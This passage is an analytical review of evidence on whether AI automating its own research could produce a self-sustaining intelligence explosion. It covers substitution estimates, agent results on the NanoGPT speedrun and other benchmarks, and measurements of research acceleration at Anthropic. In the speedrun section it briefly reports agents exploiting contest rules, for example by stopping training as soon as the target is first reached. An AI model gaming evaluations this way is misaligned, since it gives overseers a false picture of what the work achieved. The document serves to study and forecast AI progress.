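The columns are fairly close together at first, so data from companies whose staff grew tenfold may not help much in predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase. The maximum also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate of research spending suggests, the maximum falls from 4 to 2.25 with σ at 2/3, and from 32 to 7.6 with σ at 5/6.

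Even a loop with a ceiling could achieve a lot before it slowed. With σ at 5/6, equal weights, and the λ of 0.6 and β of 0.5 from the earlier worked example, unlimited labour would raise research output 32-fold. Progress would then be eight times as fast, after allowing for duplication. It would return to its starting pace after efficiency had doubled six times, a 64-fold gain, because ideas would by then be eight times as hard to find. With σ at 2/3, the speedup would be gone after two to three doublings.

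Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for sustained acceleration. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when λ is larger than β, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, it accelerates when λ multiplied by labour's weight is larger than β. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if β is negative, meaning new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

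### Two opposite answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The sample has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared research compute per employee with the cost of labour relative to compute. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes relatively cheaper, compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other. A σ of 2, for example, means a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use 2% more compute per employee.

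In their baseline version, which counts the raw amount of research compute, σ is 2.58. A value that high would allow AI labour to replace experiments almost without limit. In the other version, which counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

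The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests they were substituting compute for labour. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages, and companies did not replace such experiments with staff.

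Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on parts of the data and with other ways of measuring prices.

| Data | σ for raw compute | σ for frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimate for frontier-size experiments stays below 1, the value that separates unlimited growth from a ceiling, in every check. The baseline estimate is less stable, and falls from 2.58 to 0.89 with different compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe their estimates as qualitatively similar across these checks, but those two values have different implications for whether the loop accelerates.

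The agreement in the right-hand column is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their baseline has a different weakness. Companies may have bought more compute because investors gave them money for larger models, not because compute had become cheap relative to staff.

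Other estimates of the ratio are very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis in which experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. "Experiments" here covers all training that didn't directly produce a released model. On these figures, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, rather than a third as much. Cunningham and colleagues report similar proportions for Chinese companies and for one family of open models. An error that stayed the same over time would not affect the estimates of σ, but nobody has published figures that show whether the ratio was constant.

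The 90% share shows that developers consider experiments very valuable with their current staff. It also leaves little room to run more experiments on the same chips. Diverting all the compute from final training runs would allow only 11% more, although a developer could also take chips away from serving customers. AI researchers would need compute too, which could leave less for experiments. But a high share doesn't determine σ. Companies may devote so much compute to experiments simply because good researchers are scarce, which would change if AI made research labour abundant.

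### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

Davidson argued in 2025 that limited experimental compute need not stop the loop. AI researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, choose their experiments more carefully, and use efficiency gains to run each experiment with less compute. According to Josephson, Davidson also said that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though the number of full frontier-scale runs worldwide had fallen.

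The evidence on scale gives some support for smaller experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips, and these small runs showed that transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows. Researchers can therefore see the biggest scale-dependent advance of the period at a tiny fraction of frontier scale, at least if they already know what to look for.

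Small experiments can also mislead. The 2020 formula for dividing compute between network size and text was extrapolated from smaller models, and it was wrong partly because those models were too small. Researchers may overlook a useful method, as multi-query attention shows, or favor one that does harm at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering training data helped at low compute but became harmful at high compute.

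The larger the workforce, the smaller its experiments have to be. Suppose a developer spends nine times as much compute on experiments as on its final run, as in the estimate for OpenAI. It can run nine experiments at full size or 9,000 at a thousandth of that size. If it chooses the smaller experiments and its AI workforce then grows a thousandfold, it has to shrink them to a millionth of full size to give each researcher as many as before with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated over a similar distance, and a 25% error in the difference between two slopes changed their total by a factor of 7 to 11. That precision is enough to recognise an advance as large as the transformer, but not to choose between two methods that differ by a factor of two.

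Extrapolation also has to keep improving. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size is like having a thousand times as many experiments. This speeds up research, but if the factor stays at a thousand, it doesn't change whether the loop accelerates. For that, AI researchers would have to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments as the number of researchers grew. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that further research would improve extrapolation, but give no evidence on how much it could improve.

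Choosing experiments better could also bring a large gain. If one experiment in twenty currently leads to an improvement, researchers who always picked the right one would find improvements twenty times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from learning more from each experiment or thinking of better ideas to test. Forethought argues that good judgement matters more when compute is limited, because a method whose advantage grows with scale is harder to tell apart from its rivals in a smaller run. More capable AI might supply that judgement, but historical data on human researchers can't show how much it would help.

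Efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments only if they can keep learning from models of a fixed capability, rather than having to test ideas at the size of the latest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes the experiment and the final training run more productive by the same proportion, so a developer that had enough compute for nine full-size experiments before the improvement can still run only nine.

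Gundlach and colleagues' results make Davidson's point about steady progress harder to interpret. If old methods brought larger gains as training runs grew, measured progress could have stayed steady while new discoveries became rarer. Josephson adds that the experiments leading developers call small have grown enormously, and may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Progress with few frontier-scale experiments therefore doesn't show that researchers could keep making progress with a constant amount of compute.

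Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence on experimental compute mixed. They conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that it is unclear whether they have to. On a fixed stock of chips, the largest runs would stop growing, so full-size experiments would not need more compute over time. But the number of these experiments would stay constant while AI labour multiplied, and if σ for them is close to zero, the extra labour would add almost nothing.

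## Experiments with AI agents: do their improvements keep coming?

The evidence so far comes from human researchers, who may be a poor guide to what AI systems would achieve. Developers and outside researchers have begun to test AI agents, which are models that write code, run it, look at the results and decide what to try next, with little or no human help. These tests are easiest to interpret when the agent has to improve something a computer can score, such as the time it takes to train a small model.

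### Starting from untuned code

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

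The result improved 17-fold in eleven months, a big change in what one model can do alone. But every model starts again from the same code, so the trend doesn't show that improvements build on one another. A working day is also very little time for a person, and the comparison doesn't show what an expert would achieve in a month. The size of the gain also depends on the starting code, because code that nobody has tried hard to speed up can usually be made much faster.

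### The NanoGPT speedrun

Agents face a harder test in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Contributors set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2, so an agent that enters now has to improve on two years of work.

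In July 2026, METR published an attempt to estimate what agents' improvements to this code were worth. It plotted each agent's speedup against the money spent on running the agent and its experiments. It then looked for the budget at which people would have achieved the same speedup, which it calls the expenditure horizon. The agent is more cost-effective than people below that budget and less cost-effective above it.

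To estimate human effort, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model guess how much work went into each record. Cutting the training time by 1% took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then had six models try to beat the March 2026 record of 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100s for experiments.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons were $2,300 and $3,300, respectively. By METR's estimate of human costs, $10,000 spent on people would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

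The newer agents' gains didn't stop at any particular budget, but they became steadily more expensive. Each doubling of spending bought roughly the same extra speedup, so going from $2,000 to $4,000 helped about as much as going from $500 to $1,000. The cost of human progress, by contrast, stayed roughly level as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That would put the difficulty parameter β in Jones's equation close to zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range, and the evidence for it, two interviews and an AI model's guesses, is weak.

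The horizons depend on the estimate of human costs. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000, in which case the agent was worth its whole budget. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70–90% of their costs and METR left experiments out of the human estimate. METR thinks a thriftier setup would have made the agents cheaper without making their final code much faster.

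Both contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". This is some evidence that extra researchers can be useful even without extra experiments, although experiments on a model that trains in under two minutes are unusually cheap.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and judged about 70% of them good enough to accept. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data. But he described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models. Some changes exploited the contest's rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

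### Longer runs on the same model

Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power, has run much larger tests on another track of the speedrun, where contestants try to reduce the number of training steps. They may change only how the network's numbers are set at the start and adjusted during training. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks that spring, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the number of steps to 2,930, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

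The agents had some human help. In a talk about the project, *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) recalled that the agents no longer held the record a day or two before the release. The company then restarted them with the latest human records to build on, and they improved on those.

Prime Intellect's August study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 153 runs by 18 models. Some runs lasted about eight days. The models started from 3,290 steps, and the best claimed human result was 2,600. This table is calculated from the best results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

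| Model | Steps saved in the first day | Steps saved after that | Length in days | Final number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 284 | 8.7 | 2,726 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 125 | 2.9 | 2,920 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 195 | 3.6 | 2,930 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 162 | 3.0 | 3,018 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 | 6.1 | 3,042 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 170 | 15 | 2.0 | 3,105 |

Four of the six models made nearly half or more of their total step savings after the first day, and Opus 5 made at least a third, so a one-day test would have missed much of the progress. Only Sonnet 5 nearly stopped, but all six slowed down. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and an average of 37 a day after that. Its final step count was 17% below the starting point, a modest gain for more than a week on eight chips. The saving in compute may be smaller, because a method can need fewer steps but do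 more arithmetic in each.

The stronger models got much further than the weaker ones from the same starting point. But the leading models mostly found known techniques rather than fundamentally new methods, according to Plushcap's summary of the study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. It compares an algorithm to an apple tree and an agent to a cheap robot with short arms. The robot quickly picks the low apples, including ones that people have overlooked, but it can't reach the higher ones however long it runs.

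The model is easy to write down. Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach, x the money spent on agents and y the money spent on people. The constants a and b are the rates at which agents and people find the improvements they can reach. Then

share left to find = h × e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1 − h) × e^(−b·y)

The first term covers the improvements that both agents and people can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Suppose agents can find 30% of the improvements, and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. This table shows the share of all improvements found when a developer spends its whole budget on either agents or people, if people would find 63% of them for $1 million.

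| Budget | Agents only | People only |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $200,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $500,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $1 million | 30% | 63% |
| $2 million | 30% | 86% |

In this example, agents make more progress than people on budgets up to about $350,000, which is their expenditure horizon. The developer would do best to spend its first $135,000 on agents, because up to that point an extra dollar brings more improvement when spent on agents than on people. It should spend the rest on people, who make progress at the same proportional rate as they would have without the agents. In this model, agents therefore speed up progress only temporarily, and it speeds up again when a new AI model can reach a higher level of performance.

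Agents' work therefore also doesn't add up the way people's does. An agent may improve an algorithm as much as a person does in a week, but running it twice won't produce two weeks' worth of progress, because the first run will already have made the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could get about as far as a professional does in a week, and in another around a month, so such estimates are rough.

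The model reconciles two results that seem to conflict. Most of the possible improvements to Anthropic's starting code have yet to be made, so a good agent can make it 52 times as fast. The speedrun's code had fewer improvements left, because people had been working on it for two years before METR's agents started, and earlier agents had contributed too. An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy falls between the two. He let an agent work for two days on training code that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 helped, and together they reduced the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%.

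The model's hard limit on how far agents can get is less convincing, because METR's newer agents and most of Prime Intellect's kept finding improvements until their budgets or runs ended, though at a falling rate. The evidence for the model is also less independent than it looks, since Cunningham and Shetty worked on METR's spending study too.

The model does not rule out a self-sustaining loop either. Suppose a new AI model makes ten improvements that were out of reach before, and these make its successor good enough to reach more. If each successor makes 20% fewer new improvements than the one before (eight, then about six, and so on), the loop stops after about 50 in all. If each makes 20% more (twelve, then about fourteen, and so on), the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that the outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. A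 loop could run for a while where improvements are plentiful and then stall where they are scarce.

### Research without a score

Nobody can say in advance how to score answers to most research questions. A researcher has to decide what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. Agents may be able to do this, but scored tasks don't show whether they can.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given an unfamiliar kind of data. The researchers who had spent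 months on these questions graded the results.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, a separate allowance of chips for experiments, and internet access. The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas.

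The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were weak and settled for something less interesting. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after 5 hours. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it concluded that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist and wrote a paper arguing this. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original research, called the inference "a huge leap".

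Lack of compute doesn't explain these failures, since both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

A developer might be able to train agents to do better research by using such reviews as a score. Kirgis and colleagues see this possibility but can't tell how good the reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

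The team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and most of the same problems appeared. This agent did find a more realistic dataset. But it spent most of its $3,000 on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, and the money ran out in just over two days.

Two papers are enough to show that capable engineering doesn't guarantee good research, but too few to show how often or how soon agents would succeed across AI research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team were, as they disclose, already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Opus 4.8 was also not the strongest model available. On Prime Intellect's scored task, it closed 39% of the gap to the best human claim, while Fable 5 closed 82%. Anthropic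 had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it at full strength.

They also point out that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the work on leading models is open-ended. If most of it means improving things with a clear score, agents could speed it up a great deal without ever writing a good paper.

### When one part improves and another doesn't

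Agents have already improved code that AI developers use. Google's AlphaEvolve generates many versions of a program and builds on the best ones. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's report that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip, by 23%. The kernel is important for training Gemini, Google's leading family of models. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

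A faster kernel speeds up only its own share of the work. If the kernel took up a tenth of the training time, a 23% speedup would shorten the whole run by about 2%, and even an infinitely fast kernel would shorten it by only 10%.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same idea to explain why AI progress might come in "growth spurts". Suppose training a model takes two processes whose compute costs add up, and AI can improve only the second. Overall efficiency, A, then depends on the efficiency of the two processes, A₁ and A₂:

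1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two processes each use 50 units of resources at first, and agents make the second one 100 times as efficient. Total resource use falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency rises 1.98-fold. Further progress on the second process cannot raise the overall gain above 2-fold. If the second process had used 90% of the resources at the start, the same 100-fold improvement would have raised overall efficiency about 9-fold, with a limit of 10-fold.

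If the two processes start out using equal resources, the first doubling of A₂ raises overall efficiency by 33%, while the seventh raises it by less than 1%. A test that scored only the second process would still show steady exponential progress. This is a good reason not to infer a software explosion from any single benchmark, even one that shows a 52-fold speedup.

A spurt can also end because the process has little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double.

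How much a spurt achieves depends on what share of the work AI can improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new networks. That would be a serious limitation, because much of the past progress in pretraining came from a new design, the transformer.

But the first process may change. Once the second takes almost no resources, developers have a strong reason to move their people and experiments to the first, and a more capable model may help there too. The equation therefore gives a ceiling for each spurt but doesn't limit the whole series.

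### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to accelerate.

Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if the benefit they get from each efficiency gain doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose that each time efficiency doubles, the loop makes it grow 15% faster, but the benefit to broad capabilities from a 1% gain in efficiency shrinks by 19%. After ten doublings, efficiency is growing four times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are growing only half as fast. This could happen if, for example, better algorithms kept helping with code but other kinds of work needed data that nobody had collected.

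A narrow acceleration might still matter a great deal. It would probably be limited to work that is easy to check, which could include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, while work that depends on judgement lagged behind. The scored tasks and the two rejected papers are consistent with this, but they are too few to establish it.

Cunningham and colleagues themselves reply that narrow gains can lead to broader ones. A system built to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either algorithm would help with the messy work that narrow systems do badly.

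Human work on the speedrun has shown that a contest with a simple score and a tiny model can produce a method that matters at the frontier. In October 2024 a contributor introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's numbers during training, which cut the record time by 21%. Developers have since used it to train far larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The agents' contributions to the speedrun have so far been much less original. METR classified the first 77 records by originality, and none of the four that credited an AI system reached the top two of its four levels. Many recent human records were no more original, so these four are weak evidence about whether agents could find an advance like Muon.

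## Observation: has AI progress sped up since AI joined the research?

Set tasks measure what agents can do alone, but in most AI research in 2026, agents work with people. AI developers have started to publish figures on how much of this work their models do. If the models contribute significantly to progress, AI should be improving faster now than when people did the research without them.

### How much of the research AI does

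Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of research. Lines added per engineer rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and even Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity, The Decoder reports. People also have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new constraint inside the company.

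In September Anthropic published a broader measure, based on internal messages and documents. The company divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, and had Claude rate how much of each task AI did. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 4 AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

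Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. The figures for March to August were 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%, according to the website Globaia. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that by August AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, though it did none of it fully autonomously. The article also reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time.

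Anthropic found that Claude's ratings matched its staff's exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude's ratings are about as good as people's. But an error of one level can move a task into or out of the 26%.

If the tasks Claude led made up 26% of working time and Claude did them instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from AI's help with the other three-quarters. Epoch AI's map of 62 research tasks suggests that this help is weakest in choosing what to work on, dividing up the compute and deciding what to release, which people still do.

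In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The share can't have been above 1% at the start, and it can't grow 100-fold again. If it went from 0.2% to 20%, for example, it could grow at most another fivefold, which would leave no chips for experiments. Some of the speedup in 2026 may therefore come from moving chips to a better use, which a developer with a fixed number of chips could do only once.

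### What researchers say they gain

Technical workers who answered a METR survey in early 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In an Anthropic survey of 130 employees that spring, the median estimate was about 4 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier.

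These numbers are probably too high. The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised another staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced open-source programmers thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

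Controlled experiments, by contrast, now probably understate the gain from AI. When METR repeated its experiment with newer tools, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed tasks on which AI helps most, and METR (2026) considers its measured gain a likely lower bound. *My picture of the present in AI*, written by an outsider just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.4-fold at the start of 2026 and 1.6-fold by the time of writing.

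Even a true twelvefold gain in staff productivity would speed up progress by much less than a factor of 12. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, and a twelvefold productivity gain has the same effect as 12 times as many staff. Research effort then rises by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, and with λ at 0.6 progress speeds up only 1.6-fold. By the same calculation, a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress 1.3-fold. So the staff could be right about their own work even if the company's overall progress had sped up by much less than a factor of two.

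### Are models improving faster?

The longest public record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Using data up to the start of September 2026, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Up to that point, the best public models showed no clear further acceleration.

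Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. That raises the average gain since GPT-5 to about 19 points a year, around 1.3 times the earlier pace. This is some sign of acceleration, but it depends on one release, and Epoch AI revises older scores by a few points whenever it adds models and tests.

Observers had disagreed about an earlier jump too. Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on programming tasks in spring 2026, but Benjamin Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single model could be a fluke. The length of task that models completed 80% of the time was still on trend or slightly below it.

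In September Dario Amodei said that progress had become "drastically faster". The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, saw no sign of runaway acceleration that month. He reads OpenAI's own chart of results on real research tasks as flat through July. The chart ends before GPT-6 Astra's release, and flat scores on these tasks don't rule out faster progress elsewhere. Still, they are a good reason not to rely on tests with clear right answers.

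The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. From August to October, METR's researchers examined internal data on training and compute, interviewed staff and saw test results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

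The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. This table compares the estimates of the speedup.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5-fold |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7-fold |
| METR, Anthropic's models including newer unreleased ones | 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
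| METR, with other developers' models added | 1.4-fold |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2-fold (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single step up with no change in the rate of progress. Judging by released models alone, that could still be the case. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

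The drop to 1.4-fold when METR adds other developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025, in which case some of its later gain was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other developers may have tuned their older models to these tests, which would have made those models look better than they were and would make 1.4 too low. The first explanation fits the public record somewhat better, because the best score from any developer has also risen only about 1.3 times as fast.

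METR lists further reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes would give other developers "a roadmap". He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

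Still, METR's team had little reason to favor finding a speedup. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected a substantial one. Two of the four researchers, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, had worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which judged in September that the self-improvement loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic is good, but the size of the speedup is uncertain, and the evidence for the whole industry is weaker.

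### How much of the speedup AI caused

Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, and reported in its September system card for Opus 5.5 that it had not found one. METR later guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup in October 2026, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converts into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. These central estimates put Anthropic just below twofold, but METR's range for the total acceleration extends to threefold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish has promised a separate report on where Anthropic stands.

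METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If compute growth contributed as much as before, algorithms must account for all of the twofold increase in the pace of progress. In that case, the contribution from algorithms must have more than doubled, since compute growth was already responsible for much of the earlier progress.

As a rough calculation, each doubling of training compute is worth about 4.5 ECI points, based on the relation between scores and compute that Cunningham and colleagues use. If Anthropic's training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the industry's long-run rate, it added about 10 points a year. Algorithms then added about 5 of the 15 points a year before October 2025 and 19 of the 29 a year afterwards, nearly four times as many. If the later slope was instead 21 points a year, as a 1.4-fold speedup implies, algorithms added 11, about twice as many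 as before. Anthropic's compute may have grown at a different rate, and its index isn't identical to Epoch AI's, so these figures mainly show that a modest speedup in capability can hide a large one in algorithmic progress.

The timing makes it harder to attribute the speedup to AI. The faster slope starts in October 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026. AI assistance was already widespread by then, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI's contribution growing later. The public index had also sped up by a similar proportion in 2024, when AI wrote very little of the developers' code, so progress can evidently accelerate for other reasons, such as a new way of training models. METR's 80% is a judgement based on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see, and METR considers it substantially uncertain.

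### Why faster progress does not reveal r

Even if AI caused the whole speedup, r would remain unknown, because it depends on how much research effort the speedup took. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort were both growing 3-fold a year, which gives an r of 1, and efficiency growth then rose to 9-fold a year. If effort growth also rose to 9-fold, r is still 1. If effort kept growing 3-fold, r appears to be 2, and if it grew 27-fold, r appears to be 0.67. An outsider who sees only better models can't tell these cases apart.

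Staff, chips and AI use grew together. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend on running AI researchers. If that spending had a weight of one-tenth in research effort, OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months would alone multiply effort by about 2.5 a year. With 3-fold growth in everything else as well, total effort would grow nearly 7-fold a year. The one-tenth weight is an assumption, and the increase happened at OpenAI, while METR measured the speedup at Anthropic. Neither company has published both figures.

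Some of the extra AI labour may also have come from chips that developers bought or moved from other uses. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that alone doesn't show how much of the labour came from better algorithms.

The speedup could be a one-time jump or the start of a self-sustaining loop. Globaia reports that Ben Norman and two co-writers at the publication Scheme point out that METR's data fit either account. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months and considers further acceleration a significant risk. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in its conclusion about them.

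A January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, describes evidence that could distinguish these possibilities. Its clearest test is whether progress keeps accelerating once the supply of chips approaches its limits. Labour would then be the main input still growing, so faster hardware growth could not explain the acceleration. Nobody can run this test yet, because the world's AI computing capacity was still growing about 3.3-fold a year in 2026.

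Results from some of the other tests could come sooner. If university groups with a few chips, or Chinese companies under effective export controls, kept making large contributions to algorithms, that would be strong evidence by the post's standards, because it would suggest research needs little compute. If a developer repeatedly made up for having fewer chips with better staff, that would be medium-strength evidence. Large gains from automated coding count for less, because once AI does all the research, the scarce ability will probably be judgement about which ideas to pursue. That is a reason to give less weight to the 80% of merged code than to Epoch AI's finding that people still choose the research questions.

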